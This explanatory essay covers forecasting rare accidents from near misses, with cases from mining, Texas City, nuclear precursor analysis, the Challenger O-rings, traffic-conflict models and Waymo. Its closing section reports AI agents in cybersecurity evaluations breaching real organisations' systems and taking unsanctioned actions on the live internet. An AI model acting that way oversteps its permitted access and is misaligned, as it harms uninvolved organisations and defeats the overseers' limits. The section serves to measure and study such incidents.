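Yorio and Moore looked for the triangle in records that the US Mine Safety and Health Administration requires every mine to file, covering 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They asked whether a mine with more minor events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. There were 668 cases of a death in the following year. The table gives the factor by which one additional event multiplied the odds of such a death. The adjusted figures account for the hours worked at the mine and the other three kinds of event.

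| Event in the first year | Factor, unadjusted | Factor, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury that needed only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable accident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the unadjusted effect reflects mine size, because a mine with more workers has more of every kind of accident. After adjustment, the two middle levels of the triangle had no detectable effect. Accidents without injury still had one, although each raised the odds by only 2%. The difference is clearer in rates: mines that went on to have a death had reported 1.21 accidents without injury per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 at other mines. The relative gap was smaller for injuries with lost workdays, at 3.62 compared with 1.70.

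Yorio and Moore conclude that the data support no fixed ratio. They do calculate that about 83 accidents without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, so at 1.08 per accident it takes about 25 accidents to reach 6.63, or about 16 with the adjusted figures. An estimate that varies this much with the calculation is a poor basis for a forecast.

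A neater triangle appeared when the researchers sorted mines by total workdays lost to injury. Compared with mines that lost none, those that lost more than 100 days had 17 times the odds of a death the next year, or 2.7 times after adjustment for hours worked. However, the researchers chose these categories after trying several groupings on the same data, which partly explains the neater pattern. The analysis is also observational, and its conclusion that mines can prevent deaths by reducing minor events goes beyond the data, because careless management could cause both.

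The adjusted effect of accidents without injury probably depends on the type of accident. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, broke the same records down by cause. Roof falls made up 73% of the accidents without injury but 9% of the deaths. Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar equipment) made up 0.4% of the accidents without injury and 29% of the deaths. There were about 240 roof falls without injury for each roof-fall death, but only about 95 haulage accidents without injury for some 220 haulage deaths.

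Part of this contrast comes from the reporting rules. A mine must report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but it does not have to report a near-collision between two trucks. The ratio for haulage therefore depends on the reporting rules as well as on how dangerous haulage is.

Across all causes, the mines reported roughly 29 accidents without injury per death. Suppose a safety campaign halves roof falls, both harmless and fatal. Accidents without injury would fall by 37%, but deaths would fall by only about 4%, because most deaths have other causes. A manager who assumed a fixed ratio would expect deaths to fall by 37% as well.

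### When a ratio holds

A fixed ratio is correct under narrow conditions. If every hazardous event of a certain kind has the same probability c of causing an accident, and chance alone decides which ones do, then accidents and near misses occur in the ratio c to 1 − c. Rocks that fall from a mine roof at random moments may come close to meeting these conditions, because a falling rock kills someone only if a miner is underneath, and miners spend a roughly constant share of their time there. Halving the number of falls would then halve the deaths.

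A near-miss ratio can predict accidents only if the near misses and the accidents come from one hazard along one causal path, and the reporting of near misses does not change. Research on near-crashes as predictors of road crashes depends on the same conditions. A ratio pooled across hazards becomes unreliable when their mix changes, and any ratio becomes unreliable when a new safeguard prevents accidents but not near misses. For example, a mine that puts up a sign telling people to keep clear of a weak roof would have as many roof falls as before but fewer deaths.

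Changes in reporting can cause errors in either direction. A company that rewards low accident numbers may receive fewer reports without becoming safer, while one that encourages workers to speak up may appear to be getting worse. Yorio and Moore list underreporting among the limitations of their data.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers who relied on the refinery's low rate of workplace injuries had missed the true state of its process safety. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials contained, whereas injury rates mostly reflect slips, strains and cuts.

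The refinery had better evidence available. The board found that the tower had held too much liquid during many earlier start-ups, and that managers had not investigated these start-ups as near misses. Unlike cuts and strains, overfilling was one of the events that led to the explosion. A count of overfills would still not have given a rate for explosions without estimates of how often an overfilled tower releases its contents and how often the resulting cloud ignites. Nuclear regulators have built a programme around estimates of this kind.

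### Weighting each event by how near it came

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with a 1978 recommendation from a committee that had reviewed the first full risk assessment of American nuclear plants. The committee advised the NRC to analyse precursors with the methods used in that assessment. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

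The NRC defines a precursor as an observed event or condition that could result in core damage "when combined with one or more postulated events". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains that analysts limit which failures they postulate, because if they always assumed that the reactor vessel had ruptured, every event at every plant would be a precursor.

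Analysts start with reports that plants must file by law. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC has resident inspectors at each plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Analysts screen out the reports that clearly have little bearing on core damage. They place each remaining event on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety function either works or fails, and then calculate the chance that the remaining steps to core damage would have followed.

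Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power. The core is then damaged only if both emergency generators fail and the operators don't restore power in time. If each generator independently fails once in 100 attempts, and the operators are too slow one time in ten, the chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00001. If one generator has already failed when the storm hits, the chance is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. The two storms look alike from outside, but core damage is 100 times as likely in the second.

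The result is the event's conditional core damage probability. For a fault that persists without any accident beginning, such as a broken pump that nobody notices for a month, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses the increase in core damage probability over that period. An event counts as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, according to an NRC staff analysis of the programme's history. In a policy paper, the NRC classes an event as a significant precursor at one in 1,000 and sets targets for how many may occur per year.

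To estimate the rate of core damage, analysts add up the probabilities and divide by the operating experience:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T

Here pᵢ is the conditional probability of core damage given event i, and T is the number of reactor-years (ten reactors running for ten years make 100). The sum of the pᵢ is the expected number of core-damage accidents if the same events happened again, with each outcome left to chance.

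Suppose 100 reactor-years produce no accidents and four precursors, whose probabilities of leading to an accident were 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. These add up to 0.00121, so the estimated accident rate is about 1.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Counting only accidents would give an estimate of zero and, by the rule of three, an upper limit of 3 in 100 per reactor-year.

The largest event accounts for 83% of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on the analysts' judgment of that one event. If their figure for it should have been three times higher, the rate would be 3.2 in 100,000. If the event had happened a month after the period ended, the estimate would have been about 2 in a million.

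Real data are just as lopsided. Sattison sorts the 63 precursors from 1985 into bands that each span a factor of ten. If we assign each precursor the value at the lower end of its band, the highest one accounts for 84% of the total, and the 39 lowest together account for about 0.1%. A raw count, like Heinrich's count of accidents, would weight all 63 equally.

### The estimates and the accident record

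The programme's first report examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 0.0023 per reactor-year, or one accident in about 435 reactor-years. By the end of 1979, American commercial reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years, and there had been one such accident, at Three Mile Island. This match doesn't test the method, because the accident fell inside the period analysed. If analysts enter an actual accident as an event with a probability of 1, it alone contributes 1/435, or 0.0023, to the estimate.

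For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6 in 10,000, about 14 times lower. Precursors had not become rarer, with 58 in those two years compared with 169 in the previous eleven, so a forecast that assumed a fixed ratio of accidents to precursors would have shown no improvement. Sattison attributes the decline to more reliable systems, added protective features and fewer linked failures. Luck may also have contributed, since rare large events dominate the total and are less likely to occur in two years than in eleven.

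There is enough later experience to test the higher estimate but not the lower one. The United States has operated around 100 reactors for most of the time since, for a total of more than 4,000 reactor-years, without another core-damage accident at a commercial plant. At the early rate, 4,000 reactor-years would produce about nine accidents on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 10,000. So either the plants became much safer or the first estimate was too high. At 1.6 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.64 and the chance of none is 53%. An accident-free record would also be unsurprising if the true rate were ten times lower than that.

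The programme's reports from 1984 to 1986 gave distributions of precursors instead of an average frequency. Sattison warns against using the series to determine overall risk trends, because the selection criteria and the risk models kept changing. The first models treated all plants of the same basic reactor type alike, while from 1994 onwards analysts used 75 plant-specific models. The reporting law also changed in 1984, when plants had to start filing a detailed report on every event involving an automatic reactor shutdown. A change in the yearly total can therefore come from changes in the plants, the reporting rules or the analysis methods.

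According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts received 165 event reports for 2024, screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors. The report describes these numbers as close to historical lows.

### Counting risk twice and leaving it out

The sum of conditional probabilities tends to be too high, even when analysts' judgement is sound, because of how they normally treat failures and successes. They count a system that failed as having failed, but give a system that worked its usual probability of failure, since it might not have worked. Each system can therefore add to the total both when it fails and when it works.

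If plants with two generators lose outside power a million times, and each generator fails once in 100 attempts, both generators fail in 100 cases. Each of these counts as 1. Only one generator fails in 19,800 cases, which count as 0.01 each and add 198. Both work in the remaining 980,100 cases, which count as 0.0001 each and add 98. The estimate is therefore 396 accidents, but only 100 happen. With three generators, the estimate would be about eight times the true number.

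An analyst can avoid this by deciding in advance which part of the sequence to observe and which part to calculate. Counting only the 10,000 failures of the first generator and multiplying by the 0.01 chance that the second also fails gives the correct total of 100. Sattison explains that the early programme also took the failure probabilities for its event trees partly from the same operating events that it was scoring, so one bad failure could both add a precursor and raise the scores of others.

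These errors make a plant look more dangerous than it is, while sequences missing from the model make it look safer than it is. The first event trees covered only four ways for an accident to begin: loss of the main water supply that removes heat from the reactor, loss of outside power, a small coolant leak, and a break in a steam line. Analysts drew special trees for some events that did not fit. The programme first analysed an event at a reactor that was already shut down in its report for 1990.

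Analysts also set aside some events that looked serious because they found them impractical to analyse. From 1988 to 1992 they set aside 204 events and assigned a probability to 146 precursors. The events set aside in effect counted as zero in the total. Their number then fell to 19 in 1993 and to none in 1997. Sattison treats such events as a warning, because a noteworthy event that analysts cannot place on any tree suggests that the risk model is inadequate.

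The 1980–81 report for the NRC has separate sections on potential sources of underestimation and overestimation. These errors do not reliably cancel. Analysts can work out the factor by which double counting inflates an estimate, but they cannot quantify an accident sequence that no one has thought of. The tsunami that caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 also brought Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant, close to core damage. An analyst whose model did not include such a tsunami would have had no event tree in which to place an earlier, smaller flood.

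The near-miss estimate for the purchasing agent worked the same way. Each blocked payment counted as one-thousandth of a failure, because the check had a one-in-1,000 chance of missing it. A payment that a clerk happened to notice an hour before the transfer would count for much more. The method requires a model of everything that stands between the agent and the failure, with a probability for each part. For a nuclear plant, these probabilities come from decades of tests on pumps and generators, but someone would have to guess the chance that a clerk notices a bad payment.

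### The O-rings of the space shuttle

Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, there had been a warning sign that varied in severity, but forecasting the risk of the final launch meant extrapolating far outside the tested temperature range. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets had three joints of the type that failed, and rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On some earlier flights the gas had damaged a ring without causing an accident. On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off at 31°F, just below freezing, and broke up 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F.

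The evening before, engineers and managers discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference. A University of Waterloo statistics course uses the episode to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. Those who argued that temperature did not matter looked only at the seven flights with damaged rings, which had launched at 53°F to 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these flights each had two damaged rings and the others each had one, so no trend was visible.

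The 16 flights without damage made the link with temperature clear. All of them took off at 66°F or above, according to the table of launches in Simonoff (1999). All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.4%.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the 23 earlier launches in 1989. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of damage change in a straight line with temperature:

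log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βt

Here p is the chance that any given one of the six primary O-rings suffers damage, and t is the launch temperature. Fitting this line to Simonoff's table gives α ≈ 5.085 and β ≈ −0.116. The estimated chance of damage per ring is 14% at 60°F and 82% at 31°F, where about five of the six rings would be expected to suffer damage.

That estimate is very uncertain, since the forecast temperature was 22 degrees below anything in the data. The usual 95% interval for each ring's chance of damage at 31°F runs from 16% to 99%, so anywhere from one damaged ring to all six would have been plausible. The estimate also depends heavily on the single flight at 53°F and on the assumption that the line stays straight below that temperature.

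| Assumption | Chance of damage per ring at 31°F | Expected damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature has no effect | 6.5% | 0.4 |
| Risk stops rising below 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| Straight line, without the flight at 53°F | 66% | 3.9 |
| Straight line, all 23 flights | 82% | 4.9 |

Without the flight at 53°F, the 95% interval widens to between 2% and 99%, and the effect of temperature is no longer statistically significant. Cold rubber is less resilient and seals less well, which supports a continued rise in risk, but 23 flights cannot show how steep the rise is. Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal's *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* returned to the issue in 1991, in the journal that had published the reanalysis.

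Damage to a ring was only a precursor, because each joint had a second O-ring behind the first. Dalal and colleagues estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more if NASA had waited for 60°F. Spread over six joints, 13% is about 2.3% per joint, so only a few in every hundred damaged rings would have led to catastrophe. They had less evidence for this second step, from damage to catastrophe, than for the first, because no joint had yet failed completely. They expressed their uncertainty as a probability distribution for the risk at 31°F, with a mean of at least 16% and a median of at least 13%.

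Counting catastrophes would have been little help, because with no failure in 23 flights, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 12% per launch, whatever the weather. The damage data gave the managers a reason to think that the next launch was more dangerous than the previous ones.

Finding the right variable is easier after an accident, and statisticians in 1989 already knew that the official investigation had blamed the cold. But their hindsight advantage was limited, because engineers at the booster's manufacturer had raised the issue of temperature before the launch and first recommended staying at or above 53°F. NASA's culture also discouraged such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

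The engineers' first recommendation, to launch only at 53°F or above, required no extrapolation because it stayed within the range of past experience. The risk estimate for 31°F was imprecise, but even the low end of its wide interval, 16% per ring, was more than twice the 6.5% average on earlier flights, which was enough to justify waiting.

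## Near-crashes on the road as predictors of crashes

Road traffic is the best-tested case of forecasting accidents from near misses. Unlike nuclear plants and space shuttles, it has enough accidents to check a forecast within a few years. It also has a physical measure of how close two road users came to colliding, so researchers don't need a reviewer's opinion or a model of every safeguard.

### Measuring how close two cars came

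Researchers call an encounter a traffic conflict if the road users would probably collide unless one of them changed speed or direction. Time to collision is the time left before they would collide if neither did. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers usually record the lowest value reached during the encounter.

Post-encroachment time is the observed interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car clears the middle of a junction 1.5 seconds before a crossing car reaches the same place, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

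Both measures reach zero at a collision, but they can differ for the same encounter. If the second driver brakes hard and waits, the time to collision may fall to half a second while the post-encroachment time is ten seconds. Post-encroachment time is also defined only when both paths cross the same spot, so it does not capture an encounter in which a driver swerves away before reaching that spot.

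### From eight hours of video to four years of crashes

In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko explain the method they published in 2006, one of the earliest uses of extreme value theory to forecast crashes. They studied right-angle collisions, in which crossing vehicles hit each other, at Indiana intersections with traffic lights. They filmed each intersection for eight hours in daylight and measured post-encroachment times frame by frame, because the two automatic systems they tried were not accurate enough. They dropped four of the 16 intersections, which had fewer than 30 post-encroachment times of six seconds or less.

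They negated every gap, so that −1 is more dangerous than −4 and any value of zero or more is a collision. They divided the eight hours into 32 blocks of 15 minutes, kept the highest one to three values from each block, and fitted the extreme value distribution for maxima to those values. They let the distribution's centre vary between blocks with the number of gaps under 4.5 seconds and, at four intersections, with the volume of crossing traffic.

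If Gᵢ(0) is the fitted probability that the highest value in block i stays below zero, the chance of a collision in that block is Rᵢ = 1 − Gᵢ(0). The expected number of collisions over a long period is then

C = (N/n) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

where n is the number of blocks observed and N is the number in the whole period. Four years of daylight contain about 70,600 blocks, so the method multiplies the risk in the 32 observed blocks by about 2,200. (The text of the report gives 17,651 blocks, which is the number for one year, but its forecasts are consistent with the correct figure.)

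At the intersection with the most crashes, the fitted scale was 0.47 seconds and the shape parameter was 0.03. In a block with three gaps under 4.5 seconds, the distribution is centred on −3.9 seconds, and the chance of a collision is about one in 1,500. If every block were like this, the forecast would be about 47 collisions in four years, or 29 with two short gaps per block instead of three.

The calculation uses no crash records, so those records can independently test its predictions. It also doesn't need the fixed ratio of accidents to near misses that Heinrich's followers relied on. But it assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out.

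### Twelve forecasts and the crash records

Songchitruksa and Tarko compared their forecasts with the right-angle collisions recorded in daylight from 1997 to 2000.

| Intersection | Recorded crashes in four years | Forecast | 95% interval of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97901 | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 87909 | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
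| 87906 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 97911 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 |
| 87915 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 87907 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87933 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| 87905 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 291 |
| 97920 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.002 |
| 87930 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 112 |

Without intersection 97903, the forecasts total 53 crashes and the records total 51. The totals are close because errors cancel. The forecast for 97901 was about twice the recorded number, while six intersections with forecasts of zero had a total of 16 crashes.

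Songchitruksa and Tarko report a correlation of 0.93 between forecasts and crash records, again excluding intersection 97903. The correlation is only about 0.2 with 97903 included, and about 0.64 with both 97903 and 97901 excluded. They also describe their typical error of 5.99 crashes as fairly reasonable. Forecasting the average of 4.64 crashes for each of the same 11 intersections would have given a smaller typical error of 4.85, but that average comes from the crash records, which the method is meant to do without.

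Nine of the twelve records fall inside the 95% intervals, but an interval of 0 to 657 crashes would contain almost any record. The three misses are more worrying because their intervals were very narrow. At intersection 97905, the fitted tail had an upper limit, which implied that the shortest gap in four years would be about 1.8 seconds. A highway engineer who trusted this forecast would have had no reason to look at the intersection again, but seven collisions happened there.

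Songchitruksa and Tarko looked for causes of the two worst forecasts. Traffic often backed up into intersection 97903, so cars crawled through it and left very short gaps behind them. A one-second gap behind a crawling car is much less dangerous than one behind a car that has run a red light, but the model treated them alike. Discarding the slowest fifth of the crossings improved the fit, but the forecast was still not close to the crash record.

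At site 97905, it rained during the afternoon rush hour on the day of filming. Gaps grew longer as traffic increased, probably because drivers were more careful in the rain. The forecast extrapolated that day's cautious driving to four years.

A simulation indicated that a few weeks of observation would make the intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash records. Longer observation would not have solved the problem at 97903, however, because the extra hours would have included more crawling cars.

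The forecasts were better at ranking intersections than at counting crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko also calculated the most dangerous value to expect once in four years, and its correlation with the crash records was 0.63 across all twelve intersections. An engineer could use this to decide which intersection to rebuild first, but not to estimate a crash rate.

### Later tests

*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* applied the idea to 4,189 freeway lane changes, again with post-encroachment times, and compared block maxima with the peaks-over-threshold method. According to the literature review in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, peaks-over-threshold did better, but the prediction error was relatively high.

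Peaks-over-threshold forecasts depend on the choice of threshold. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) fits one distribution to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones, and estimates the threshold between them from the data, which removes one arbitrary choice. The evidence comes from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia.

Habitual risk-taking can also distort a forecast. Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, studied pedestrians in Dhaka, who often cross through moving traffic and accept very small gaps. Short post-encroachment times are therefore common there even on ordinary crossings, so the usual formula overestimates crashes. They report that correcting the formula for habitual risk-taking reduces the overestimation.

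Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated traffic conflicts instead of filming them, which would let planners test a junction before anyone builds it. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each of five intersections in Leeds, using two driver models, one that follows fixed rules and one trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. They then fitted a tail model to the times to collision and compared its forecasts with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

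Conflicts from the learned model gave forecasts in line with the crash records. The rule-based model gave no meaningful forecast, which Liu and colleagues attribute to not having calibrated it to each intersection. Counting the crashes in the learned model's simulations also gave poor forecasts. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because the model had learned from many near-crashes but almost no crashes, which are very rare in even the largest driving datasets.

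This result is useful to anyone who simulates rare failures because it suggests that a simulator can be realistic enough to produce near misses and still be wrong about the failures. The test is small, though. Three crashes in three years are compatible with a true rate between 0.2 and 2.9 a year, so a forecast for a quiet intersection can agree with the crash record and still be several times too high or too low.

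### Near-crashes seen from inside the car

Naturalistic driving studies fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record months of ordinary driving, so they can show why a driver came close to crashing, which cameras at a junction can't. The 100-Car study in the United States defined a crash as any collision between the car and something else, and a near-crash as a conflict that "necessitates a quick, severe evasive maneuver". It recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022).

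A larger American study, SHRP 2, recorded about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. According to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), an algorithm found possible events by searching for harsh braking, swerves and similar signs, and specialists then watched the video to decide what had happened.

The first study has about 11 near-crashes per crash and the second about 3.5, although they define near-crashes similarly. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a crash. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020) explains that the lowest of the four severity levels in SHRP 2 covers tyre strikes with little risk, and that only crashes in the top two levels are likely to be reported to the police. A driver who clips a kerb while parking adds to the crash total. Using one study's ratio to forecast crashes in the other would therefore give an error of about a factor of three,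 even before accounting for differences between the drivers.

It is harder to tell whether near-crashes and crashes share causes, because sixty-eight crashes are too few to divide by cause and compare with near-crashes of the same kind. The definition also creates a difference between the two groups, since an event counts as a near-crash only if someone reacts in time. A driver who falls asleep and drifts off the road makes no evasive manoeuvre, so few near-crashes match this kind of crash. Distracted drivers who look up at the last moment may or may not avoid the crash, so they appear in both groups.

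The choice of events can affect which causes look important, because a factor may matter more in some groups of events than in others. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* therefore distinguishes seven groups, including run-off-road crashes, crashes in which the driver was at fault, and all crashes and near-crashes combined.

### How far an automated car must drive

Automated vehicles are a simple example of the problem of rare failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles these vehicles would need to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the vehicles would need to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5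 years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, has nearly covered that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires that nobody died over those miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, whereas Waymo has released new software along the way.

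Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which are common enough to compare much sooner than deaths alone. The table is based on Waymo's figures for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers over Waymo's distance | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 |
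| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 |

Waymo produced this analysis, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The main difficulty is that human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes. Waymo estimates from federal figures that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, and it adjusts the first row for this. It doesn't adjust the other two rows, which if anything understates its advantage there. The human figures also leave out freeways.

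### What could have predicted those crashes

Developers had three kinds of early evidence. The oldest is the disengagement count, the number of times a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. This count depends on the test driver as well as the car, since a nervous driver takes over sooner. It is also unavailable once the driver's seat is empty, as it was for all 271.3 million miles above.

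A developer can learn more from a disengagement by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and counting each simulated collision as a counterfactual crash. The simulation has to predict how other road users would have reacted in the last second or two. The Leeds experiment gives some reason for caution about such predictions, because crashes were the part of traffic that its learned model reproduced badly. Unlike in that experiment, though, the developer starts from a real encounter, so less has to be simulated.

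Conflict measures are the third kind. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who fitted extreme value models to times to collision from automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These models estimate how dangerous a road is at a given moment, not the crash rate of the automated vehicles themselves.

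Waymo's downloadable files list miles, crash reports, human benchmarks and the areas driven, but not takeovers, simulated crashes or conflicts, so they can't be used to check any of those three measures against the company's crashes. Waymo describes its crash record as a check on the safety case it makes before each release. But the published comparison is with human drivers, so it can't show whether the company's own forecasts were accurate.

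### Whether human near-crashes are a guide to automated ones

An automated car may come close to crashing for different reasons than a person does. People look at their phones, fall asleep and misjudge speeds. An automated system doesn't get tired, but it may fail to detect an unusual object or misjudge what a cyclist is about to do. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes among human drivers depends partly on how often people recover at the last moment, and software may recover more or less often.

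Waymo's record supports this objection, at least for crashes. Its injury crashes are a very different mix of types from those expected of human drivers.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
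| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of human drivers' total and nearly half of Waymo's. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so in many of Waymo's, another driver may have hit the Waymo car from behind. If so, some of the relevant near-crashes are those of the drivers behind the Waymo cars.

The human ratio of injury crashes to serious ones did not hold for Waymo either. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. The chance of three or fewer would have been under 1% if the human ratio had applied. Differences between cities didn't carry over either. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo has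 only 1.2 times as many.

A forecast based on human ratios would have been too high in both cases, which is the safer error. For another company's system, it could be too low. A system that handled ordinary traffic smoothly but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian could have few minor crashes and many serious ones.

Extreme value methods partly avoid this objection, because a developer can fit the tail to the automated car's own conflicts without a ratio from human drivers. But the car may not record some failures as dangerous conflicts. If it doesn't detect a pedestrian, it won't register a short time to collision or brake. Hard-braking events, which *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) proposes as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, would miss the same cases, though a roadside camera would catch them.

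Waymo could test the method on its own data by fitting a tail model to the conflicts from its first 100 million miles, forecasting the injury crashes in the next 170 million, and comparing the forecast with the actual count for each type of crash. The second period had more than 100 injury crashes, so chance alone would shift the total by only about 10%. That would make the test much more precise than one based on 58 crashes at 12 intersections.

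## Near misses and incidents in the records of AI agents

Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 make it possible to calculate a failure rate for AI agents, much as road researchers calculate crashes per mile. In each, an organisation published how often agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests and how many test runs it had checked. In these tests, a tester tells an agent to break into a made-up target to measure its abilities. The agent fails if it attacks a real person or organisation instead.

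### Three breaches in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

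Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. If the incidents were independent, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. A true average of 0.62 incidents would produce three or more 2.5% of the time, and a true average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing these two averages by 141,006 gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs.

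Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the three incidents are not independent. One outside company built all the tests in which the breaches happened, and the same misunderstanding about internet access led to all three.

The count has also risen since July, because Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident in September. It had happened in January, in a set of runs that the first search missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is modest evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic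 also already knew what these four looked like.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, about 2,600 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell in six weeks because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, not because the models had become safer. In most of the added transcripts, the agent presumably had no occasion to attack anyone.

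The rate rises just as sharply when only dangerous situations are counted. Anthropic built simulated tasks that recreate elements of the incidents, including one that the agent can solve only by going outside the limits of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the incident that worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of its runs on that task. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

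The failure was therefore rare mainly because the dangerous situation was rare. If that situation led to a breach 80% of the time, three breaches would imply about four such situations in 141,006 runs. More runs of the same kind would improve the estimate of how often testers make this configuration mistake, but would help little in estimating how often ordinary work puts an agent in a similar position.

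Anthropic's tests before release had not included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. This was an unintended version of the gap that Schwarzer and Niekum created on purpose in the password game, where they left a rare kind of task out of the evaluation set.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in late July. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

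Of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined runs, for which the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on their pooled rate.

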